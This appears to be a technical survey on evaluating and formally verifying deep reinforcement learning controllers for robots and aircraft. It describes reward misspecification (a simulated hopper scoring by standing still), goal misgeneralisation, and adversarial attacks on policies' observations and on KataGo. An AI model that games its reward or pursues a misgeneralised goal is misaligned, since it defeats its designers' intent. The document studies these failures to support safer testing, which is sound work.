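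Larger networks and randomly masked images improved results on new CoinRun levels. Making actions more random during training helped more than any standard method against memorisation that Cobbe and colleagues tried. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that policies for continuous control also generalised well once the simulation was varied enough, but memorised more when they observed natural data. This could matter for a drone that learns from a limited set of real camera images.

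Robot developers, including those of X-Nav, have since commonly trained policies in varied simulations. This makes it harder for a policy to memorise one environment, but it can still rely on whatever all the simulated environments have in common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports 2025 tests on modified Atari games, which suggest that the problem persists.

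Memorisation also affects how an assessor should count trials. Suppose a warehouse robot completes 10,000 missions without a collision in the 20 layouts where it trained. The zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the collision rate per mission, but only for those layouts. To learn about other warehouses, the developer has to test the robot in new layouts, and each layout counts as one trial however many missions the robot runs there. If it had no collisions in 100 new layouts, drawn at random from those it will meet in service, it could still have collisions in up to 3% of the layouts it meets in service.

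### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

*Reward misspecification* means rewarding behaviour the designer does not want. The driving rewards that score a crash higher than staying parked are an extreme case. Henderson and colleagues describe a milder one in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot meant to hop forward. The robot earns about one point for each time step it does not fall, so it can earn about 1,000 points by standing still for the full 1,000 steps. Policies trained with an algorithm called DDPG learned to do this. In another task, a simulated swimmer could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing, more than the average of 107 that PPO achieved.

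The intended behaviour earns more reward in both tasks, and TRPO averaged 2,965 on Hopper and 214 on the swimmer. A better algorithm can therefore help when poor behaviour is rewarded but the intended behaviour is rewarded more. It does not help with the driving rewards, where it would only get better at collecting points for trips that end in crashes. The learning curve rises in either case, and Henderson and colleagues recommend showing videos of the trained policy as well as its returns.

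Recent work has begun to test reward functions. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses measures based on those of Chan and colleagues to compare how different reward functions affect the consistency of training and the worst results after training. Its policies defend computer networks, but a robot developer could make the same comparison.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

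A policy can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so running to the right and collecting the coin earn the same reward. When *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin, the trained policy still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, often passing the coin on the way.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a policy still acts competently in a new environment but behaves as if it had a different goal from the intended one. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gives two possible conditions for it. Either the training environments are not varied enough, or something coincides with the goal during training but not once the policy is in use.

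Suppose a delivery drone trains in simulated clearings where the landing pad is always in the centre. In service, it reaches a clearing with the pad at the edge, flies smoothly to the centre and lands on a picnic table. Its speed, attitude and touchdown would pass checks on landing quality. If the drone could not fly steadily in the new clearing, it might wobble or drift, which a monitor could detect.

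*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans ahead using one model of how the world responds to its actions and another of what earns reward. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model can make the policy better at reaching the wrong goal.

More varied training reduced the problem in the 2021 experiments, but the variety has to include cases in which pursuing the false goal doesn't achieve the real one. If the coin is out of place in only one of 1,000 training levels, a policy that always runs to the right loses at most 0.1% of its average return. Training could easily stop before correcting such a small loss.

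*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore proposes training the policy to minimise its largest regret across environments. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible return in an environment and the return that the policy gets there. In the level with the misplaced coin, the policy's regret is the full value of the coin, however rare such levels are, so the training algorithm has to correct the mistake.

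The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises average return, but not training that approximately minimises the largest regret. In simulated grid worlds, ordinary randomisation of the levels still produced policies with the wrong goal. Current regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find a policy that met the objective. They also cannot correct a mistake that appears only in environments the simulator never generates. For example, if the simulator always put the pad in the centre, a drone that had learned to fly to the centre would have zero regret.

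These demonstrations all come from games and grid worlds, so they show that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in aircraft or robots.

### From an algorithm to the policy that ships

Most of these experiments evaluate an algorithm by averaging its results over many training runs. But a manufacturer installs a single policy, and the average doesn't show whether that policy works. Even an algorithm with excellent average results may have produced one of its rare bad policies, or a policy that has memorised its training layouts. Conversely, a manufacturer can use an algorithm that fails in 30% of its training runs if testing shows that the chosen policy works.

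Rahn and colleagues found another sign that separate training runs produce different policies. When they gradually blended the weights of two policies from the same run, the mixtures nearly always worked, even if the policies were more than 100,000 updates apart. Mixtures of policies from different runs often failed completely. The researchers suggest that each run may specialise in its own kind of behaviour.

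Developers often train with several seeds and keep the best policy. This is sensible, but it spoils the test that they used to choose. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each of which collides in 4% of episodes, and tests each one in 100 episodes. A given policy has a 1.7% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean record is

1 − (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰)²⁰ ≈ 29%.

If the team picked that policy and applied the zero-failure formula, it would claim a collision rate below 3%. To get a valid limit, it has to test the chosen policy again in new episodes.

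The developer also has to show that the policy in the vehicle is the one that passed testing. *GzDRL* confirmed that its policies were identical by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from all the weights. An assessor could compare the tested and installed networks in the same way. Recording the seed and the exact software lets the developer reproduce the policy, as long as the reward, simulator and training code don't change.

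## Searching for failures in trained policies

Running more ordinary test episodes is an inefficient way to find out how a chosen policy fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured this on a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. From random starting postures, a typical policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes, while a directed search typically needed 33 episodes to find a fall. A random test of 300,000 episodes, slightly longer than training, would still have had a 6.5% chance of showing no falls.

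Most episodes in random testing cover conditions the policy handles easily, and a success gives little information about which conditions to test next. A *directed search* uses earlier results or the policy's weights to choose the next test. It can change the policy's observations, the starting state, events during an episode or an opponent's behaviour.

### Small changes to observations

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies that play four Atari games from screen images. They first calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the policy's preference for its chosen action. They then shifted every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction weakened that preference:

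η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

Here x is the image, η is the change to it, and J measures how far the policy's output has moved from its original choice.

Random noise does much less damage than a directed change of the same size because its effects mostly cancel. As a simple case, suppose the output depends on each of d inputs with equal strength w. If every input changes by ε in the harmful direction, the output shifts by εwd. If the directions are random, the typical shift is only εw√d. The Atari policies take in four images of 84 by 84 pixels, so d is 28,224 and the directed change shifts the output 168 times as far. For the delivery vehicle's 48 range readings, it would shift the output about seven times as far.

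On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 per pixel often cut the score by at least half. All three training algorithms produced vulnerable policies. Huang and colleagues also calculated changes using one policy and applied them to another trained for the same game. The transferred changes were less effective but still lowered the score in most games, so an attacker may not need a copy of the network.

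Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, wrote the attack as an optimisation problem over a whole episode. At each step, an adversary ν replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), which it must choose from a set B(s) of allowed readings. The policy π acts on the false state, but the simulator continues from the true one. For a frozen policy, the strongest adversary solves

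min over ν of E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where aₜ ~ π(· | ν(sₜ)) and ν(s) ∈ B(s) for every s.

The resulting worst-case value of each state satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′ and R is the reward. The term γV(s′) makes the adversary plan ahead. For example, it could steer the delivery vehicle gradually towards an obstacle with readings that each cause only a slight error.

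Zhang and colleagues approximated this minimum with several attacks on simulated robots, limiting how far each reading could change. They also trained more robust policies by penalising the largest change in action that any allowed false reading could cause. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

| Simulated robot | Training | No perturbation | Random perturbation | Strongest attack |
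|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper | Robust | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker2D | Ordinary PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker2D | Robust | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary PPO | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Robust | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random perturbations reduced the ordinary policies' return by at most 8%, while the strongest attack of the same size reduced it by about 80%. Robust training helped on all three robots, though the hopper still lost more than half its return under attack. Simply attacking the policy during training worked badly. A hopper attacked in half of its training steps averaged a return of only 174 even with unperturbed observations.

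A later paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), proposes alternately training the policy and its adversary, so that the policy faces new attacks as it improves.

### How fast a small error grows

A single small disturbance can also change an episode if the closed loop amplifies it. The *maximal Lyapunov exponent* λ measures the average rate at which two nearly identical runs move apart. If δ₀ is the initial difference between them, the difference after t steps is approximately

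δₜ = δ₀ e^(λt).

With λ = 0.1, an error of 10⁻⁶ reaches size 1 when e^(0.1t) = 10⁶, which gives

t = ln(10⁶) / 0.1 ≈ 138 steps.

At ten steps per second, that is about 14 seconds. Making the initial error ten times smaller delays this by only 23 steps, because the growth is exponential. The formula holds only while the difference is small, since a robot's joints and speed have limits. If λ is negative, the two runs converge.

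In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) estimated these exponents for policies on seven simulated tasks. They trained policies with three algorithms, using three seeds for each, and tracked how initial differences of 10⁻⁴ changed over 1,000 steps from 20 starting states. Without any control actions, the exponent was zero on every task. Policies trained with SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. On the four walking, standing and running tasks, policies from all three algorithms had positive exponents. The differences grew exponentially but stayed within a limited range of states, which is the usual definition of *chaotic* behaviour.

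In one example, Young and Pugeault changed a walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees. The runs visibly diverged after about 50 steps and had clearly different total rewards, although the simulator and policy were both deterministic.

Chaotic motion does not necessarily mean failure. Two walkers can be out of step and both stay upright. Policies trained with the third algorithm, Dreamer V3, moved chaotically even on the simple tasks, but their rewards there were stable because they kept circling within a high-scoring region. On the four harder tasks, small differences grew in the rewards as well as in the motion.

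Young and Pugeault then added a penalty to Dreamer V3 for actions whose predicted consequences spread widely. The last two columns below show how long an error of 10⁻⁶ takes to reach size 1, estimated by applying the growth formula to Young and Pugeault's exponents.

| Task | λ, ordinary | λ, with penalty | Steps, ordinary | Steps, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | 82 | 211 |
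| Walker, walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | 86 | 98 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.034 | 0.028 | 410 | 488 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 927 | 588 |

The penalty reduced sensitivity in six of the seven tasks, but only one exponent became negative. When Young and Pugeault added random noise to every observation, the penalised policies did better on four of six tasks and about the same on the other two.

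When a policy is chaotic, a successful test run is weak evidence that it will succeed from an almost identical start. Engineers also need the exact starting state to reproduce a failure in the simulator, because rounding a logged value may change the outcome.

### Adaptive stress testing

Many failures depend on a sequence of events, such as two gusts followed by a late correction. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely sequence that makes a system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats this search as a separate reinforcement learning problem, in which the learner controls the environment and learns to make the system under test fail.

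At each step, the learner observes the simulator's state s and chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust or a pilot's turn. Its reward is

- log p(x | s) for each disturbance, where p is the probability density of that disturbance in normal operation;
- a large bonus if the episode ends in a failure;
- −d if the episode ends without one, where d is how far the system was from failing.

The miss distance d guides the search before it has found any failure, because a near miss scores better than a wide one. The logarithms steer the learner toward likely failures, since adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the flare policy lands too hard after either one severe gust with a probability of 0.0001 or three moderate gusts with a probability of 0.1 each. The severe gust lowers the learner's score by 9.2 points and the three moderate gusts lower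 it by 6.9 in total, so the learner chooses the moderate gusts.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences by repeating four steps:

1. Follow the branches with the highest estimated reward, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
2. Add a new disturbance at the end of the chosen branch.
3. Complete the episode with random disturbances.
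4. Use the total reward to update the estimates along the branch.

The method works even without access to the simulator's internal state. The learner chooses the random seed for each step and can return to any earlier situation by replaying the same seeds.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search requires only a simulator, so it would work the same way on a learned policy, although ACAS X's logic is not a neural network. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time.

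The search chose the pilots' worst manoeuvres, so these percentages are not collision rates. Across about 6 million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X failed in this way in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

In some failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond. An instruction to climb then sent the lower aircraft towards the higher one. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and followed the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

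The method can also compare two systems by looking for encounters in which one fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starting situations, Lee and colleagues found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only the older TCAS failed. A developer could use the same comparison to check whether retraining a policy introduced new failures.

### Learning from weaker policies

A miss distance is not always available. Uesato and colleagues' search uses only whether each episode failed, so they needed another way to guide it. They assumed that policies from early in training fail more often than the final policy, but in similar situations.

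During training, the researchers recorded each starting condition, the stage of training and whether the policy failed. They trained a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure. To test the final policy, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

| Task | Random testing: episodes per failure | Directed search: episodes per failure | Typical improvement |
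|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

These are medians over five policies per task. The savings in time were smaller because the second network also needed training. With training time included, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

The same predictions can make importance sampling more efficient. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Their approach would miss a kind of failure that never appeared in the weaker policies. Rerunning the starting conditions that caused failures during training was less reliable and found no failures in one humanoid policy.

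More recent directed tests include Imrie and colleagues' trials close to the obstacle (2025) and the importance sampling on the four-legged Go2 (2026).

### Opponents trained to win

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) applied directed search to simulated robot contests, such as a penalty shootout between two humanoids. The victim policies had already trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The attacker can affect the victim's observations only through its own movements.

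The clearest evidence that a very strong policy can still fail in repeatable ways comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The opponents did not play Go well, but they led KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the strategy and consistently beat KataGo without a computer's help.

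*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training, and the improved program reliably beat the original attacker. But a new opponent, trained with only 6% as much computing power as KataGo, won 91% of games against it using a different trick. That trick worked less well when KataGo searched more positions before each move, but another attacker still won 56% of games against a later version that searched very deeply.

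Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo resisted the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version, beat it in 81% of games. Switching KataGo to a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

A robot developer who retrains a policy on the failures from one search could face the same problem. The new policy may pass that search because it has learned those particular cases, so the developer should search again from scratch.

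### Which failures need an attacker

A common objection to these searches is that the failures they find would never happen in service, and this is largely true of the strongest attacks on observations. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, random errors of the same size did little harm, so ordinary sensor noise would rarely reproduce the attack. Huang and colleagues' smallest changes would be lost if the image were stored in the normal 8-bit format, which rounds brightness to steps of about 0.004, so an attacker would have to insert them after the camera had recorded the image.

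But some sensor errors are systematic. A misaligned laser scanner can shift every reading in the same direction for a whole mission, and such an error may lie within the set B(s). Engineers can test the policy against likely biases separately, without letting an adversary choose the error freely at every step.

| Search | What it changes | Could it happen without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on observations | Many readings at every step | Rarely in full, but a constant sensor error could have a similar effect |
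| Lyapunov exponent | The starting state, very slightly | Yes, from almost any small disturbance |
| Adaptive stress testing | Wind, traffic or people's actions | Yes, if the disturbance model is realistic |
| Search guided by weaker policies | The starting conditions | Yes, because they come from the ordinary test distribution |
| Trained opponent | Another agent's behaviour | Mostly not, unless someone wants the policy to fail |

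Even a search over natural disturbances can produce implausible failures. Lee and colleagues judged many of the failures from their search to be extremely unlikely, including one group in which a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. Their simulator left out the early traffic warnings that would make a real pilot less likely to do this. Someone who knows the operating conditions therefore has to review each failure before the developer decides whether to fix it.

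Failures that occur only under attack still matter if somebody has a reason to attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy. For a delivery robot in a locked warehouse, a wet floor is probably a more urgent concern than an attack.

### When a search finds nothing

One confirmed failure disproves a claim that the policy never fails in the tested conditions, but a search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues point out that when their search found no near-collision, either none was possible from that starting position or the search had missed it.

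A weak search can easily make a policy look more robust than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' humanoid experiments, the ordinary policy's average return was slightly higher under one of the attacks than with no attack. A developer who tried only that attack might have considered the policy robust, but the strongest attack reduced its return by 83%.

The zero-failure formula assumes randomly sampled episodes. A directed search that finds no failures does not put an upper limit on the failure rate unless the tester knows how the search chose the conditions and corrects for it. The search may have covered one dangerous region thoroughly and never reached another.

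A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence that a policy is reliable if the same search finds known failures in an older version of the policy, or in a copy with a deliberate flaw. An assessor would also want to know which conditions the search could change, how many episodes it ran and whether a different method gave the same result. The policy could still fail in a case that no search tried, and only a mathematical proof can rule out failure for every input in a stated set.

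## What has been proved about learned controllers

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. For a neural network, engineers write the property as a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. For the delivery vehicle, the property might be that the network does not command full speed on both wheels whenever the range readings show an obstacle within 30 centimetres straight ahead. A program called a verifier looks for an input that meets the input condition but produces an output that breaks the output condition. If it finds one, the developer has a counterexample to study. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input that meets the input condition, including those nobody tested.

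As with test evidence, a developer who retrains the policy has to repeat the proof.

### Bounding the output of a small network

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. At least one of the two terms is always 0, so y is the distance between the inputs and never exceeds 1. A developer might want to prove that y stays below 1.5.

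*Interval bound propagation* passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic does not account for the two terms being unable to both equal 1.

A verifier can find the right answer by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second term is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first term is 0 and y is again at most 1. But each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

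The verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving both ranges gives four squares, and interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 1 in each. Halving every input range once produces 32 pieces for a network with five inputs, but about 280 trillion for the delivery vehicle's 48 range readings.

A third method keeps track of how each term depends on the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both terms gives

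y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, so the verifier gets the exact answer without splitting. In larger networks these linear bounds are usually loose too, so modern verifiers use these bounds first and split only the cases they cannot settle. This is called *branch and bound*.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The worst-case running time of every known exact verification method therefore grows exponentially with the size of the network.

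### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Katz and colleagues developed their verifier for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X that gives turning advice to uncrewed aircraft. The designers of ACAS Xu computed this advice by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter to find the action with the best expected outcome in each situation. The resulting table needs more than 2 GB, which is a problem for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, less than 3 MB in total, to reproduce the table's scores.

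The ACAS Xu networks were trained with supervised learning, so they are not deep reinforcement learning policies in the strict sense. But they map observations to actions as a policy does, and a verifier works the same way however the networks were trained.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

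The verifier, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows mismatches between a ReLU's input and output, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve all the others.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
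|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
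| Intruder close and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues proved three further properties, each for one network. One of the two false properties was too strict. The 35 networks that violated it sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score, but this was acceptable because they tend to repeat their previous advice. The counterexample to the other property was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table. It confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

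Reluplex can also prove that no adversarial input exists within a given distance of a test point, which a search that finds none cannot do. At one test point, it found a change of 0.05 in the network's inputs that altered the advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could.

These proofs partly restore the link between requirement and code by showing that a written requirement holds for the network as a whole. But each property covers only one piece of advice at one moment. For example, proving that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision.

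### Matching the whole table

Proving a few properties leaves most of the network's behaviour unchecked. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) instead make the system agree with its lookup table at every point. They used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance.

After training, they ran each network on every input in the original table and stored the correct advice for the inputs it got wrong in a smaller table, called a *safety net*. In use, the system first looks for the current input in the safety net and runs the network only if the input is not there. The system is therefore correct for every input in the original table, however inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network needs a larger safety net.

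| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and safety net | 5 MB | 234 MB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GB or more that a table for ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. HCAS, for example, fixes both aircraft at a single speed. Storing the advice in an array, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MB for HCAS and 36 MB for VCAS, so the networks save no memory. They might save memory for the full ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues estimate at about 1.2 billion points per network, but nobody has yet built a safety net of that size.

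The guarantee also covers only the table points. HCAS uses 41 values for the intruder's direction, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, and the system rounds each real measurement to the nearest point. The original system interpolated between points. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that came closer to covering the inputs between points. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers to check that the network agreed with the table throughout each box, and stored the boxes where the proof failed, but they did this for only one combination of speeds and one time to loss of separation.

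Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every input meets EASA's objective for a bound on generalisation error, since no unseen inputs remain. This requires a table of correct answers, which a policy trained by trial and error does not have. It also requires few enough inputs to check. Even if each of the delivery vehicle's 48 range readings had only ten possible values, there would be 10⁴⁸ possible inputs.

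### From one decision to a trajectory

Even perfect agreement with the table does not prove that aircraft avoid each other. For that, the proof has to include their motion. If the state is x and the policy π chooses the action π(x), the next state is

x′ = f(x, π(x)),

where f is a model of how the system moves. *Reachability analysis* starts with a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, then repeats this for each further step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. If one of them lies entirely inside the goal, the system is certain to arrive.

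Interval bounds are even looser here because the error builds up with each step. Suppose a robot is x metres from a line and the policy moves it halfway there at each step, so π(x) = −x/2. If x starts between −1 and 1, the action lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic adds these ranges as if they were unrelated, which gives a next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range extends to 58 metres from the line, although the robot is within a millimetre of it. Better methods keep the relation between position and action or divide the states into smaller sets, which takes more computing time.

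According to Christensen and colleagues, Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop results in 2019 for the collision avoidance networks in HCAS and VCAS. In a later comparison of verifiers on air-to-air collision avoidance, no verifier could both settle every case and handle large problems.

*Certificates* avoid computing trajectories altogether. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state and changes in a known direction at every step. A *Lyapunov function* V shows that a system approaches its goal. It works like stored energy that runs down:

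- V(x) = 0 at the goal;
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else;
- V(x′) < V(x) at every step outside the goal.

A *barrier function* B shows that a system stays out of danger. For two thresholds α > β,

- B(x) ≤ β for every starting state;
- B(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state;
- if B(x) ≤ β, then B(x′) ≤ β.

The system starts below β and cannot rise above it, so it never reaches an unsafe state. Some runtime monitors also use barrier functions to correct commands.

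Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two in one function. It has to be at most β in every starting state and at least α in every unsafe state. For every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ β, it must also satisfy

V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε,

where ε is a fixed positive number. If V has a lower limit, it cannot keep falling by ε forever, so the system must reach the goal. It never passes through an unsafe state on the way, because V never rises to α.

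Each of these conditions involves at most one time step, so a verifier can check them without following the policy through a whole mission. Finding a suitable function is the hard part.

### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues used this approach on a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another in two dimensions. It has a mass of 12 kilograms and thrusters that push with up to 1 newton in each direction. It has to come within half a metre of its target and obey a speed limit that falls from about 0.22 metres per second at 10 metres away to 0.2 at the target.

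They first trained policies of different sizes with PPO and ran each 4,000 times. All but the smallest network docked in at least 99% of runs. The share of runs that stayed within the speed limit varied from 5% to 100%, with no clear relation to network size. A policy with two layers of 64 neurons docked and stayed within the speed limit in every run. By the zero-failure formula, its failure rate is at most about 0.08% for the tested starting positions.

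Reachability analysis did not work on this task. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) describes dividing the states into cells and using a verifier to find which cells the spacecraft could move to from each one. The analysis kept finding loops, in which the spacecraft could apparently circulate through the same cells without docking. Dividing the cells further produced longer loops. A loop does not prove that the spacecraft would circulate, because it may enter a cell in a state from which it would not move to the next cell in the loop.

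The same paper reports more success after the researchers redesigned the policy to make it easier to verify. They cut its two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, removed two inputs and started training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150. They also changed the reward to encourage a more direct approach, because the original policy sometimes flew steadily away from the target before turning back.

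They then used *k-induction* to check whether, within k steps of any state in a given set, either the distance to the target or the speed would fall by at least a fixed amount. The set covered positions up to 25 metres away in each direction and speeds up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction, divided into 71 regions. The verifier proved this for every region, with k between 1 and 12. The slowest region took 72 minutes.

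Speed cannot keep falling forever, so the spacecraft must eventually move towards its target, provided that it stays within the states Mandal and colleagues checked. It could later move away again, so this does not prove that it docks. They left the additional property needed for docking to future work.

The certificates gave a complete proof. The researchers represented V with a second network, which had two layers of 30 neurons, and trained it together with the policy. A verifier searched for states that broke one of the conditions. The researchers added points near each counterexample to the training data, retrained both networks and repeated the cycle until the verifier found no more.

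Using a single certificate, the researchers proved that the modelled spacecraft docks from starting positions up to 3 metres away in each direction, but all attempts at 4 and 5 metres failed to finish within 12 hours. They then chained five certificates for five policies, each guaranteeing that the spacecraft reaches the region where the next one applies. This extended the proof to 11 metres in about 5.7 hours. From any of those starting positions, the modelled spacecraft docks without exceeding the speed limit.

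This is a much stronger result than test runs without failures, but reinforcement learning with PPO supplied only the initial policy. Retraining then adjusted the policy's weights to satisfy the certificate, without using a reward, and the proof covers only the retrained controller. The distance of 11 metres is also far short of the 150 metres in the original task.

### Network size, horizon and input type

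Verifiers have improved greatly since Reluplex. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest in which tools try to prove or disprove properties of the same networks within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The table shows some of the 25 problem sets.

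| Problem | Adjustable numbers in the network | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| Certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 4 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

The largest network is about 500,000 times the size of the quadrotor's, but the question about it is much easier to state. The tools must check whether small changes to the pixels of one image can change its label. For the quadrotor, they must check stability over a whole region of states, which is closer to what an aircraft needs. The tools did not necessarily solve every case in the contest.

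The taxiing problem has only four inputs because its designers replaced raw camera images with a second network, which generates the controller's runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof covers every image this network can produce, but not a real camera image with glare or a puddle that the network never learned to generate.

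*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) found that methods for checking one decision at a time are the most mature. Methods for checking whole trajectories have no standard benchmarks, and the computation they need grows quickly with the number of steps.

Some methods look for all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map this set for a VCAS network. The approximate method PREMAP mapped about 91% of it in 13 seconds, and two sampling methods mapped about the same share in under a second, with small errors. A developer may prefer a faster map for debugging, but the missing 9% could contain a failure that matters for certification.

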